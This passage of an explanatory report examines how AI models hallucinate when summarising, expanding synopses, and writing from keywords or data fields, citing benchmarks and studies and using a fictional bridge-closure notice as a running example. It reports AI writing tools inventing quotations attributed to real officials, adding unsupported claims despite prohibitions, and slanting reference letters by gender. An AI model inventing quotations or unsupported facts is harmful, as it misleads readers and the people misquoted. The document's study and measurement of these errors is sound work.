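A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. When Vectara introduced the new articles, it reported that several of these models had hallucination rates above 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%. One explanation is that a model trained to work things out adds its own conclusions to a summary even when the prompt forbids inferences.

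The explanation covers two kinds of addition. A model that reasons about the Fernby notice might write "The bridge will reopen on 14 April." This breaks the rule against inferring, but it isn't a hallucination as defined here, because the notice supports it. The model might also write "Drivers should expect long delays", which is plausible but unsupported. HHEM could flag either sentence, so a rise in the overall rate wouldn't show which kind had increased.

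The best evidence would come from the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The old Vectara board has a few such comparisons, along with pairs of related DeepSeek models:

| Models | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal and high | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini, low and high | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
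| DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 8.0% | 7.7% |

The original DeepSeek pair fits the explanation very well, and R1's summaries were slightly shorter than V3's, so length can't be the cause. But the later pair shows almost no difference, and both pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. For GPT-5, more reasoning went with far fewer hallucinations, and the 3.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap for o4-mini could be due to chance, and its standard setting, between low and high, had the lowest rate of the three, 4.6%.

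FACTS Grounding also gives mixed evidence about reasoning models. In the original version, o1-preview and o1-mini came last with about 62%, well below GPT-4o's 78.8%. In the current version, o3 and o4-mini are at the bottom, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reason before they answer, are near the top. GPT-5 with reasoning came first in the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested 37 models in Chinese. That ranking combines faithfulness with world knowledge, and reasoning could help with one and harm the other.

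Reasoning in general therefore doesn't make summaries less faithful, but the way particular models learned to reason may. The effect could be stronger on long, technical articles than on news stories. The GPT-5 comparison used the old articles, so it can't rule this out.

To test this directly, researchers could have one model with adjustable reasoning summarise the same long articles at each setting, within a fixed range of lengths. People who don't know the setting would then sort the claims added in the summaries into correct deductions, unsupported inferences, facts from outside the article and contradictions. If the explanation is right, unsupported inferences should increase with the amount of reasoning, even when the other kinds don't. Where researchers can read the intermediate steps, they could also check whether an inference appears there before it appears in the summary. If they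 delete it from the steps and let the model continue, it should appear in the summary less often.

If only correct deductions increased, the high rates would be largely due to the detector. An editor willing to print deductions such as "The bridge will reopen on 14 April" could ignore much of the difference between the models.

### Summaries in medicine

Leaderboards use one general prompt, but people who need summaries at work usually ask for them to be written for a particular reader and purpose. *Faithful by Design* tested summaries of this kind, using the results of 200 completed clinical trials from a public US registry: 146 of cancer treatments, 34 in mental health and 20 of treatments for type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for doctors, one for patients and one for the organisations that pay for treatment, making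 1,800 in total.

The source was a short record with seven fields, such as the number of participants, the treatments and the results. The prompts asked for 150 to 200 words, prohibited information from outside the record and told the model to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in.

One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) in six respects. These are four of the averages:

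| What the annotator checked | Average score |
|---|---|
| No claims beyond what the trial data support | 1.55 |
| Correct numerical results | 2.29 |
| Balance between positive and negative findings | 2.71 |
| Correct statistical claims | 2.73 |

For 51 summaries to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 of them must have scored 1, meaning that 45% to 73% clearly violated the rule against unsupported claims. For numerical results, at most 18 can have scored 1. The models were much better at copying numbers than at leaving out what the record didn't support.

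This rate is high for models that were explicitly told not to add anything. The task may have encouraged additions, since summaries for patients often need explanations that a strict annotator could count as unsupported. The sample was also small, at 51 summaries, and only one person annotated it, so there is no way to tell how much of the result reflects that person's strictness.

Errors in medical summaries differ greatly in importance. Asgari and colleagues found an average of roughly one hallucination that could have affected diagnosis or treatment for every five consultation notes they studied.

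The GPT-4 study found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while Vectara counts whole summaries and found them in 8.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. At 1.47% per sentence, about 11% of eight-sentence summaries would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent. That is close to Astra's rate, and the remaining difference could easily come from the documents, the prompt or the people and programs doing the checking.

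## Writing an article from a synopsis

An article written from a synopsis usually has to add claims, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum number.

The Fernby notice contains about five claims: the council will close Mill Lane bridge, the closure starts on 3 March, it lasts six weeks, the repairs will cost £420,000, and buses will use Station Road. If an article based on the notice makes 50 distinct claims, at least 45 of them must come from inference, outside knowledge or invention. The Fernby article in the first section makes eight claims in 45 words, and at that density an article with 50 claims would be only about 280 words long.

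If an article has f times as many distinct claims as its synopsis, the share of claims that come from elsewhere is at least

1 − 1/f

That is 80% when f is 5, 90% when it is 10 and 95% when it is 20.

### Where the extra claims come from

A writer can infer some further claims from the notice, such as a repair cost of £10,000 for each day of the closure. With effort, they might find ten, though few would interest a reader. The other 35 would have to come from outside knowledge or invention.

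This invented article has additions of all three kinds:

> Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 March for six weeks. The repairs will cost £420,000, or £10,000 for each day of the closure. The bridge, which dates from 1887, will reopen on 14 April. Frost can loosen the mortar in old stone bridges, and engineers found cracks in two of the arches last autumn. Buses will use Station Road, which will add ten minutes to the journey into town. Traders on Mill Lane are worried. "We are sorry for the disruption," a council spokesman said.

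| Addition | Likely origin | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The repairs cost £10,000 a day. | Inference | Divide £420,000 by 42 days |
| The bridge will reopen on 14 April. | Inference | Count six weeks from 3 March |
| The bridge dates from 1887. | Outside knowledge | Look in the council's records or a local history |
| Frost can loosen mortar. | Outside knowledge | Look in an engineering reference |
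| Engineers found cracks. | Invention | Ask the council for the inspection report |
| Bus journeys will take ten minutes longer. | Invention | Compare the bus company's timetables |
| Traders are worried. | Invention | Ask the traders |
| A spokesman apologised. | Invention | Ask the press office for the statement |

The middle column gives only likely origins, because an editor can find out whether there is evidence for a claim but not how the model arrived at it.

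The sentence about frost is true in general, but here it implies that Mill Lane bridge is made of stone and that frost damaged it. A checker who looks up only the literal claim would approve the sentence, and readers would still believe an invented cause.

### What LCFO measures

Meta's *LCFO*, released in December 2024, tests summary expansion directly. It contains 252 documents of about 5,000 words each from seven fields: news, politics, law, science, literature, Wikipedia and conversation. Native English speakers with writing or editing experience summarised every document at about 20%, 10% and 5% of its length. A model then received one of these summaries and a prompt to expand it by a factor of 5, 10 or 20, to at least the length of the original document.

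The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all now old. Human ratings cover only the fivefold expansions of 102 documents, which came to 306 texts. Ten data analysts did the rating, and each text received three sets of scores. They gave it 0 to 4 points for each of six qualities: coverage of the main ideas, cohesion, richness of detail, creativity, lack of repetition and interest. They also gave an overall score from 0 to 10, and these are the averages:

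| Kind of text | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic articles | 7.69 | 3.45 | 4.17 |
| Book chapters | 6.69 | 5.12 | 5.16 |
| Short stories | 6.32 | 5.43 | 5.36 |
| Screenplays | 5.00 | 3.80 | 4.48 |
| All | 6.43 | 4.47 | 4.80 |

The score doesn't measure how many hallucinations a text contains, because none of the six questions covers whether the added details are true or supported by the summary. A text with no additional details gets 0 for richness, and one with no original details gets 0 for creativity. An expansion of the Fernby notice that kept strictly to the facts would therefore lose eight of the 24 points, while adding the cracks and the apology would help an article score points on both questions.

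The researchers left news, law, politics and Wikipedia out of this part of the test because those texts contain so many facts. They say models might invent factual information, which would be harmful in practice, and their evaluation doesn't check whether what the models add is true. This is a sensible choice for a test of storytelling, but it excludes the fields in which an editor most needs to know how often expansion introduces errors.

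It also includes one fact-dense field, academic articles. The prompt for these gave the model a summary, the title and the names of the original sections. A model expanding a 1,000-word summary of an experiment into a 5,000-word article would probably have to add details of the method and results that the summary omits. The raters saw the summary but not the original article, so they could not check such details. GPT-4o-mini could therefore have earned its 7.69, the highest score in the table, with articles full of invented measurements or with articles that avoided them by staying general.

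*LCFO* also includes about 15 questions and answers for each document. Raters recorded whether each expansion contained the answers. This is a useful test of what a model has lost from the synopsis, but it doesn't detect what the model has added.

### Continuing a news article

Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *UHGEval*, looked for unsupported content in a slightly different task. They gave five Chinese language models the opening of a real news article and let them continue it without further instructions. This resembles expanding a synopsis because the model starts with a few facts and must produce more. The continuation can be checked against the rest of the published article.

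To build a collection of natural hallucinations, the researchers:

1. Ranked the five continuations of each article by fluency and kept the best three.
2. Had a language model extract the keywords from each, such as names and figures.
3. Chose the continuation with the smallest share of keywords that also appeared in the real article.
4. Had GPT-4 mark the keywords that the real article showed to be wrong, with reasons.
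5. Had people check GPT-4's labels, and kept the continuations with confirmed errors.

This reduced the candidates from 17,714 to 5,141. In the final collection, 31% of the keywords in stories about sport, the economy and markets were hallucinated, compared with 25% to 26% in other kinds of news. A typical continuation had about eight keywords, of which two or three were hallucinated.

None of these percentages is a hallucination rate for the models, because the third step selects the continuation that looks least like the real article and the fifth discards every continuation without a confirmed error. The difference between kinds of news is more informative because every kind went through the same selection. It fits the idea that figures are especially hard to guess, although the search for exact matches may also have favoured continuations with wrong figures. The models are long out of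 date, so the study is now mainly useful for its method.

### Reference letters written from biographies

Additions can also be slanted. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, write reference letters from short biographies. They adapted the biographies from Wikipedia and made versions that differed only in the person's name and gender. After discarding failed attempts, they had 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

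To find hallucinated content, they split each letter into sentences and used an entailment classifier to compare each sentence with the whole biography. They counted any sentence the biography did not entail as hallucinated. This rule is very strict for a reference letter, because a biography can establish that someone has appeared in six films but not that she is "a joy to work with" or that the writer is pleased to recommend her. The method therefore counts ordinary courtesies as hallucinations, along with invented praise.

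Wan and colleagues then compared the hallucinated sentences with the complete letters, measuring the share of sentences in each that were formal, positive or "agentic" (presenting a person as leading or taking the initiative). In ChatGPT's letters for men, the hallucinated sentences were more formal and more positive than the letters as a whole. In its letters for women, the hallucinated sentences were less agentic. The researchers conclude that hallucination amplifies gender bias.

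The statistics don't support that conclusion as it stands. The tests checked only for higher values in the hallucinated sentences about men and only for lower values in those about women. Every test that failed to find the expected difference had a p-value of 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means that the difference went clearly in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's hallucinated sentences were therefore more formal, more positive and less agentic than the complete letters for both genders. Alpaca's differences also went in the same direction for men and women. The simplest explanation is that hallucinated sentences contain more praise and fewer career facts than the rest of a letter, whoever it is about.

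The complete letters provide better evidence of bias. ChatGPT's letters for men contained significantly more agentic sentences than its letters for women. Because the matched biographies gave the same career facts, much of that difference probably lies in what the model added. A direct test would compare the hallucinated sentences about men with those about women. Someone who uses a model to write references could run a small version of this test by changing the name and pronouns in the notes and comparing the two letters.

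### Invented quotations and sources

Recent cases show several ways in which a model can produce a false quotation.

A model may invent a quotation because the request calls for one. In 2024 a reporter at the *Cody Enterprise*, a newspaper in Wyoming, resigned after a rival paper questioned his stories. Baker reports in *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns* that seven people, including the state's governor, indicated that they had not made remarks attributed to them. The reporter conceded that his AI writing tool might have made up the remarks. In East Idaho News' *Wyoming reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake quotes and stories*, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, described how this can happen. A user gives the program a criminal affidavit and asks for an article that includes quotations from local officials.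 If the affidavit doesn't quote any officials, the program can meet the request only by inventing the quotations.

A model can also add invented words to a genuine quotation. In one of the Wyoming stories, the governor's spokesman told Fortune (2024), part of the governor's statement came from a news release about an appointment and the rest appeared to be fabricated. Such a quotation is harder to spot than a wholly invented one because a search for the genuine part finds the release.

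A third way is to put quotation marks around a summary. On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". The quotation stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. According to the newspaper's correction, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as his words. Even when a summary is faithful to someone's opinions, putting it in quotation marks tells readers that the person used those words.

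Editing can have the same result even when the writer starts with a real quotation. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in his book about AI and truth failed later checks. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and believes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. The book had gone through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had also come across invented sources, including false web addresses and DOIs (the codes that identify academic papers), which were easy to catch because they led nowhere. The quotations that survived editing read smoothly, so editors had no similar sign that something was wrong.

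These cases can't show how often models invent quotations. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a list of such mistakes for the trade publication *Press Gazette*, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted articles appeared without such mistakes or how many invented quotations went unnoticed. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) announced the retraction of an article with fabricated quotations and said that, after a review of recent work, the case appeared to be isolated.

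*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) comes closer to measuring a rate. It ran Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, on newspaper articles and separately on the quotations of more than 50 words within them. Articles that Pangram classed as AI-written had a 23.9% chance of containing a quotation it also classed as AI-written, compared with 3.4% for articles it classed as human-written.

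However, an AI-written quotation isn't necessarily invented, since a press office may have used AI to write a statement that the official approved and the newspaper copied correctly. The method also ignores short quotations, such as the six-word apology in the Fernby article. The study's examples of hallucination include many quotations that resemble real ones but have different wording, much like those Rosenbaum describes.

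Quotations are among the easiest additions to find in an expanded article. A short program can extract everything between quotation marks and search the synopsis for the same words. It should search for the whole quotation, since part of it may be real, and an editor should also check the speaker's name. If the synopsis contains no quotations, the program only has to count the quotation marks in the article.

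### Can a model check the article?

A model can check an article against its synopsis and correct it. *NeoQA* (2025), a test of question answering, includes news articles that a language model wrote from outlines of fictional events. The model wrote at a temperature of 1, which was meant to make the articles varied but also made hallucinations more likely. It then compared each article with the chosen points of the outline in two separate steps, one to remove content that diverged from them and one to add anything missing. Because the events are fictional, the outline and the accompanying notes on people and places contain all the facts about them.

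In real news, an editor may want to keep the true additions, so the checker needs knowledge of the world to identify them. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested whether models could judge the claims in news stories written by the models themselves. GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM, wrote 92 stories from prompts that contained deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. The researchers split the stories into 1,337 claims by hand and reworded each one to make sense on its own. They asked both models whether the claims were true and checked the answers with their own searches.

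These are GPT-4o's results for the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with the results of a Google search for each claim:

| GPT-4o's verdict | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

Search made the checker more useful but less cautious. When it gave a verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time without search and 16% with it. Irrelevant search results caused 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search, and faulty reasoning caused another 27. In the remaining ten, the search had found nothing.

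GPT-4o also gave verdicts on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search returned no results. Most of these verdicts were correct, partly because about three-quarters of the claims were false, so a model that treated a lack of evidence as a sign of falsehood would often be right. An article expanded from an accurate notice might contain many true local details that nobody has put online, which such a model would reject.

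Local news was much harder than national or international news. Without search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, faulty reasoning or no verdict on 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% of the others. Yao and colleagues suggest that national events appear more often in training data. They also found that models judged stable facts, such as a player's nationality, better than events. Claims about the cracks in Mill Lane bridge concern a local event, so they are among those a model is least able to check.

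In the earlier study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 was the best model at recognising hallucinated news, but it judged only 70% of keywords and 57% of whole sentences correctly. Half the examples were hallucinated, so guessing would give 50%. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better on both tests. But if the council has never published its inspection report, even a better model with a better search engine can't confirm the cracks, so someone has to ring the council.

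### Reporting the rate

Many checkers give the same label to false claims and claims for which they find no evidence. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), an automatic checker that searches Wikipedia is instructed to call both "unsupported". It would give that label to "The bridge dates from 1887" if Wikipedia gave the year as 1902 or had no article on the bridge. For an expanded article, where most claims may be additions, using one label hides the difference between a model that gets facts wrong and one that adds details nobody can check.

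*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) distinguishes proven errors from suspected inventions. The researchers reviewed 983 generated news articles by hand and found signs of hallucination in about 3%. In 0.75% of the articles, a statement contradicted verifiable facts. The other 2.25%, or three-quarters of the flagged articles, contained suspected inventions, including people and research, that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute from public sources.

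The 3% is low partly because the study compares articles with the world and not with a source. A true addition doesn't count, and neither does an invented detail that the reviewers found too ordinary to suspect. To report on expansion from a synopsis, a checker can add a comparison with the synopsis and record each claim in one of five groups:

- **Supported:** the synopsis states the claim or it follows from the synopsis.
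- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with the synopsis, even if it is true of the world.
- **True addition:** the synopsis doesn't settle the claim, but a reference confirms it.
- **Checkable false addition:** the synopsis doesn't settle the claim, and a reference refutes it.
- **Uncheckable addition:** neither the synopsis nor the references settle the claim.

The report should name the references, because they determine which additions are uncheckable. The cracks in the bridge can't be checked with only a search engine, but the inspection report would show whether they are a true or a false addition.

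Suppose a newspaper tests two models on 20 notices and each model writes articles of 50 claims. These invented results show why one number isn't enough:

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 300 | 300 |
| Contradictions | 10 | 30 |
| True additions | 350 | 150 |
| Checkable false additions | 40 | 20 |
| Uncheckable additions | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the notice is the only permitted material, every addition counts as a hallucination, and both models have a hallucination rate of 70%. If only contradictions and additions proven false count, both have a rate of 5%. Yet an editor would find their articles very different, because model B contradicts the notices three times as often as model A, and half of its claims are additions that nobody can verify. If all the unverifiable additions were false, the error rate would be 35% for model A and 55% for model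 B.

The length of the articles belongs in the report too, since a longer article needs more additions. A short record for model A might read:

We gave the model 20 council notices with about five claims each. Its articles averaged 50 claims. We checked the claims it added against the council's website, the bus timetables and the county archive. Of the 1,000 claims, 1% contradicted the notice, 4% were additions that these sources refuted, 35% were true additions, and 30% were additions that we could neither confirm nor refute. Eighteen of the 20 articles contained a quotation that wasn't in the notice.

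## Writing from keywords and data fields

A synopsis makes statements, so a checker can compare an article with them. Keywords only name things. Suppose an editor gives a model "Mill Lane bridge, 3 March, £420,000, Station Road" and asks for one sentence of news. The model has to decide what happens on 3 March, what the money pays for and what Station Road has to do with the bridge. It might write:

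> Station Road reopened on 3 March after £420,000 of work on Mill Lane bridge.

This sentence uses all four keywords and reads like local news. But it puts the work before 3 March, when according to the notice the bridge closes for repairs from that date. Nothing in the notice suggests that Station Road was closed, either. A judge who has only the keywords can't find these errors, because a true sentence could use the same keywords. Even if "closed" were added to the list, the judge couldn't tell whether it applied to the bridge or the road.

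### What CommonGen measures

The standard test of writing from keywords is *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). Each item is a set of three to five everyday nouns and verbs, such as "dog, frisbee, catch, throw". The system has to use all of them in a sentence about an ordinary scene. "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" is a good answer, while a sentence in which the dog throws the frisbee is grammatical but implausible.

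The test scores coverage and plausibility. Coverage is the average share of the keywords that appear in the output, in any grammatical form. The test measures plausibility with SPICE, an automatic metric that compares the things and relations in the output with those in sentences people wrote from the same keywords. Five graduate students also ranked the outputs of six systems.

The two scores can differ widely. ConstLeven, a system that builds the required words into its output, covered 94.5% of the keywords, close to the 95.3% covered by T5-Large, the best language model. But the students ranked ConstLeven's sentence first only 3.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for T5-Large, even though they saw only keyword sets that every system had covered. People scored 52.4 on SPICE and T5-Large scored 28.9. All of these systems are now old.

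CommonGen doesn't score truth, because the keywords come with no facts to check a sentence against. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses CommonGen to test whether newer models include required words, gives a sample sentence for "guitar, sit, front, microphone" about a man singing in front of a shop. Neither the singing nor the shop is in the keywords, but such additions are welcome in this test. A model that does well on CommonGen is good at inventing sensible connections between words, and the same skill makes the sentence about Station Road convincing.

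### Forcing words into a text with beam search

A model may leave out some of the keywords in its prompt. Lexically constrained decoding prevents this by changing how the program picks tokens. The usual version builds on beam search, in which the program develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* by Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) uses a version called dynamic beam allocation, which works roughly like this:

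1. Start with an empty text and a list of the required words.
2. Extend each candidate with its most likely next tokens, and also with the next token of any required word it still lacks, however unlikely.
3. Group the candidates by how many required words they contain, and keep the most probable few in each group.
4. Repeat these steps, but let a candidate end only when it contains every required word.
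5. Output the most probable finished candidate.

Grouping the candidates helps keep improbable ones in the search. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.02 and no required words, while another has a probability of 0.0001 and includes "£420,000". An ordinary search would soon drop the second. With grouping, the program compares it only with candidates that contain the same number of required words, so it can keep the candidate long enough to build a sensible sentence around the amount.

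The last step compares the sentences' probabilities without checking whether they are true. The model will therefore output the sentence about Station Road reopening if it assigns that sentence a higher probability than the true one.

The method is also slower. With five candidates at a time, Mao and colleagues needed 33 minutes instead of 25 to summarise a test set, and with 50 they needed 10 hours instead of 2.5. On CommonGen, the method reduced T5-Large's coverage from 95.3% to 84.0% and its SPICE score from 28.9 to 24.3. Lin and colleagues don't explain why a method designed to include every word reduced coverage. They conclude that it harmed all the models, although two weaker ones, GPT-2 and T5-Base, gained slightly in both coverage and SPICE.

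### Templates with slots

A template is a simpler way to include the keywords. A person could write "[Place] will close from [date] for repairs costing [amount]" and have a program fill the slots, but they would need a new template for every combination of keywords. *AutoTemplate* (Iso, 2024) trains a model to write the templates.

To make the training examples, Iso took ordinary texts and replaced the chosen words with numbered slots. The model learned to produce the text with slots when given the list of words. At the end, a program puts each word into its slot. The model sees the words as well as the slot numbers, so it can tell that one slot will hold a date and another a place. For the bridge keywords, it could produce either of these templates:

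- Slot 1 will close from slot 2 for slot 3 of repairs, and buses will use slot 4.
- Slot 1 reopened on slot 2 after slot 3 of work, ending the diversion along slot 4.

Both include every keyword, but only the first agrees with the notice.

Iso tested AutoTemplate on two tasks. In the first, it wrote sentences from one to six keywords taken from news stories or Yelp reviews. It included all the keywords every time, while InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that had the keywords in its prompt, did so about 92% of the time. In the second task, it summarised news articles and had to mention every name and other entity that appeared in a human-written summary. This table shows how often each system included all of them:

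| System | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| BART, without the list | 26.1% | 46.7% |
| CTRLsum, with the list in its input | 75.5% | 86.3% |
| AutoTemplate | 100% | 100% |

AutoTemplate's summaries also shared more words with the human-written ones than CTRLsum's did. However, both systems received the entities in the order they appear in the human summary, which gives some information about how the entities are related that an editor's list of keywords might not.

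The sample outputs contain errors that these scores don't detect. Given the keywords "nail, salon, always, world", AutoTemplate wrote a review by someone who had visited a nail salon for over a year and found the prices "out of this world". The original review used that phrase to praise the workmanship. In a summary about the boxer Amir Khan that had to include 18 entities, CTRLsum included ten and AutoTemplate all 18. But AutoTemplate's summary describes Khan as preparing to fight Floyd Mayweather in Las Vegas on 2 May. Mayweather's opponent that day was Manny Pacquiao, and the same summary later mentions their coming fight.

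Iso acknowledges that including the required words doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful. The method makes misspelt or invented names less likely in the slots, but the model still writes the text between them.

### Required words in summaries

When the model also has a source, a required word can direct it to the right fact. Mao and colleagues used a program to extract key phrases from news articles, discard any already in the model's ordinary summary, and require up to three of the rest in a new summary. In one case, the ordinary summary described the singer Tom Jones as returning to the BBC's version of the talent show *The Voice UK*, and requiring "ITV" in the new summary corrected the broadcaster.

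Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and judged the constrained summary better than the ordinary one in 34% of pairs, about the same in 52% and worse in 14%. A summary could count as better because it added supported information, so the 34% can include summaries that removed no error. The sample is small, and the annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45.

A required word corrects at most the detail it states. Requiring "three" changed the number of attackers in one summary from two to three, which Mao and colleagues list as a successful correction. But both versions place the attack in Glasgow, while the human-written summary places it in Edinburgh.

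Other required words forced errors into summaries that had been correct:

- **A second name for someone already mentioned.** An ordinary summary called Prince Charles's wife the Duchess of Cornwall. When the program required "Camilla", the model kept the duchess and gave the couple a son called Camilla.
- **The wrong form of a word.** Requiring "Americans" turned one man who received a French honour into two.
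- **A word with no place in the sentence.** Requiring "Britannia" in a summary about the royal yacht left the name alone at the end, after the full stop.

A word that isn't in the source can also force the model to invent something, as "engineers" would in a Fernby summary. Even a word from the source is risky if the sentence is about something else. If an editor wants one short sentence about the cost of the repairs and requires "Station Road", the model might write "Repairs to Station Road will cost £420,000." Before requiring a word, the editor can try to write a true sentence that contains it and meets the other requirements.

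A phrase is safer than separate words because it specifies some of the relations between them. Mao and colleagues required generated summaries to include four words from the human-written summary. Four random words raised the ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, from 16.5 to 17.7, while four consecutive words raised it to 27.7. But much of the larger gain comes from the matching pairs within the phrase itself. Pasting the phrase onto the end of an ordinary summary gave a score of 26.1.

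### What data fields add

Data fields state the relations that keywords leave out. The same four keywords become three fields:

| Thing | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane bridge | closes from | 3 March |
| Bridge repairs | cost | £420,000 |
| Buses | will use | Station Road |

A judge with this table can see that it doesn't support the claim about Station Road reopening. The model no longer has to infer how the items are connected, but it can still misread a field or add to it.

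Fields can also leave out information such as units. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, found that models guessed any units missing from the data. Guessing may be harmless for a temperature, but a wind speed could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. In Fernby, a model could turn a field that reads "duration: 6" into a closure of six days.

Kasner and Dušek tested models on five kinds of data: weather forecasts, mobile phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics and facts about people, places and other things. There were 100 test inputs of each kind, and crowd workers and GPT-4 separately marked the errors in the outputs. The study illustrates its error labels with a description of a phone:

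| Data | Text | Label in the study | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about where it is made | Produced in Finland | Not checkable | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Display: 320 × 240 pixels | A 320 × 320 display | Incorrect | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Colours: black, blue, grey | Available in black | Misleading | Faithful, with a misleading omission |

The crowd workers marked at least one error in 76% to 86% of the texts by three small open models and in 61% of those by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 marked errors in even more texts. These models are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. With the simplest data, the short lists of facts, the models mostly added uncheckable statements, averaging about one per text, compared with only 0.11 incorrect statements. The weather data seemed the most complicated, and the forecasts written from them were the longest texts,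 averaging more than eight errors each.

The counts are more reliable than the marks on individual words. The crowd workers and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as wrong, but only 6% of all words were marked by both.

In another early study, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) had ChatGPT write from knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts in the same form as the Fernby table. Around 10% to 15% of its texts contained hallucinated information.

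### Error rates in newer models

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) tested newer models on Kasner and Dušek's test inputs, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table gives the average number of errors per text, including stylistic errors. The last column is for a small model (1.7 billion parameters) that they trained on texts a larger model had written from similar data.

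| Text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from lists of facts | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey reports | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Captions for health statistics | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 4.47 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The small model's results show why additions and misreadings need separate scores. After training, the model almost stopped adding facts, averaging 0.05 uncheckable statements per text across the five tasks, compared with 0.53 without the training. But it still often misread the data, averaging 1.13 incorrect statements per text, against 0.50 or fewer for the large models. The trained model also included more of the data than the untrained one, so it hadn't reduced its errors by writing less.

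Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) looked at errors in relations more closely in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They gave nine open models sets of one to nine facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for one or two sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The prompt prohibited additions, omissions and inferences. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, then sorted the errors. These are the shares of texts with each kind, for facts that the models themselves had classed as true:

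| Error | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Reversed relation | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Wrong relation between the right things | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Wrong person, place or thing | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Missing fact | 0.3% | 9.7% |

Large models rarely make these mistakes when the input is short and the instructions are strict. When they do, they get a relation wrong about as often as they add something.

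The rates depend heavily on the judge. In the same texts by large models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview flagged unsupported information in 3.2% and Kimi K3 in 0.6%. When the models had classed the facts as altered, DeepSeek's rate was 10.7% and Kimi's was 0.7%. Kimi K3 agreed much better with human labels, so its lower rates are more credible.

The researchers had altered some of the facts to see whether models would replace them with what they had learned in training. Llama 4 Scout gave the historical date of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, when the data said 2013. Such cases were rare. Faithfulness, scored from 1 to 5, averaged only 0.05 points lower for altered facts than for true ones.

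### Product descriptions and advertisements

In the tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-4.1's worst task was describing phones, where it made more than twice as many errors as Qwen3-32B. This may be because a model that has learned a lot about phones has more to add to a list of specifications. Song and colleagues didn't test this, but comparing descriptions of well-known phones with descriptions of invented ones would test it directly.

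A detail that a model adds to a product description may be true of an earlier version of the product but false of the one on sale. For example, the model might mention a headphone socket that the newer version of a phone doesn't have. Omissions can also mislead. If a phone comes in black and blue but its description says only "available in black", a customer who wants a blue one may leave.

Advertisements are riskier when the model has only keywords. Iso mentions advertising as a common use for required words. Suppose a shop asks for an advertisement using "jacket, rain, £60". The obvious sentence is "Stay dry in the rain with this £60 jacket", which implies that the jacket is waterproof. Nothing in the keywords supports that, and "rain" may be on the list only because customers search for it. With a field such as "water resistance: light showers only", the writer could describe the jacket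 accurately and a checker could compare the advertisement with the field.

### Scoring coverage, relations and added facts

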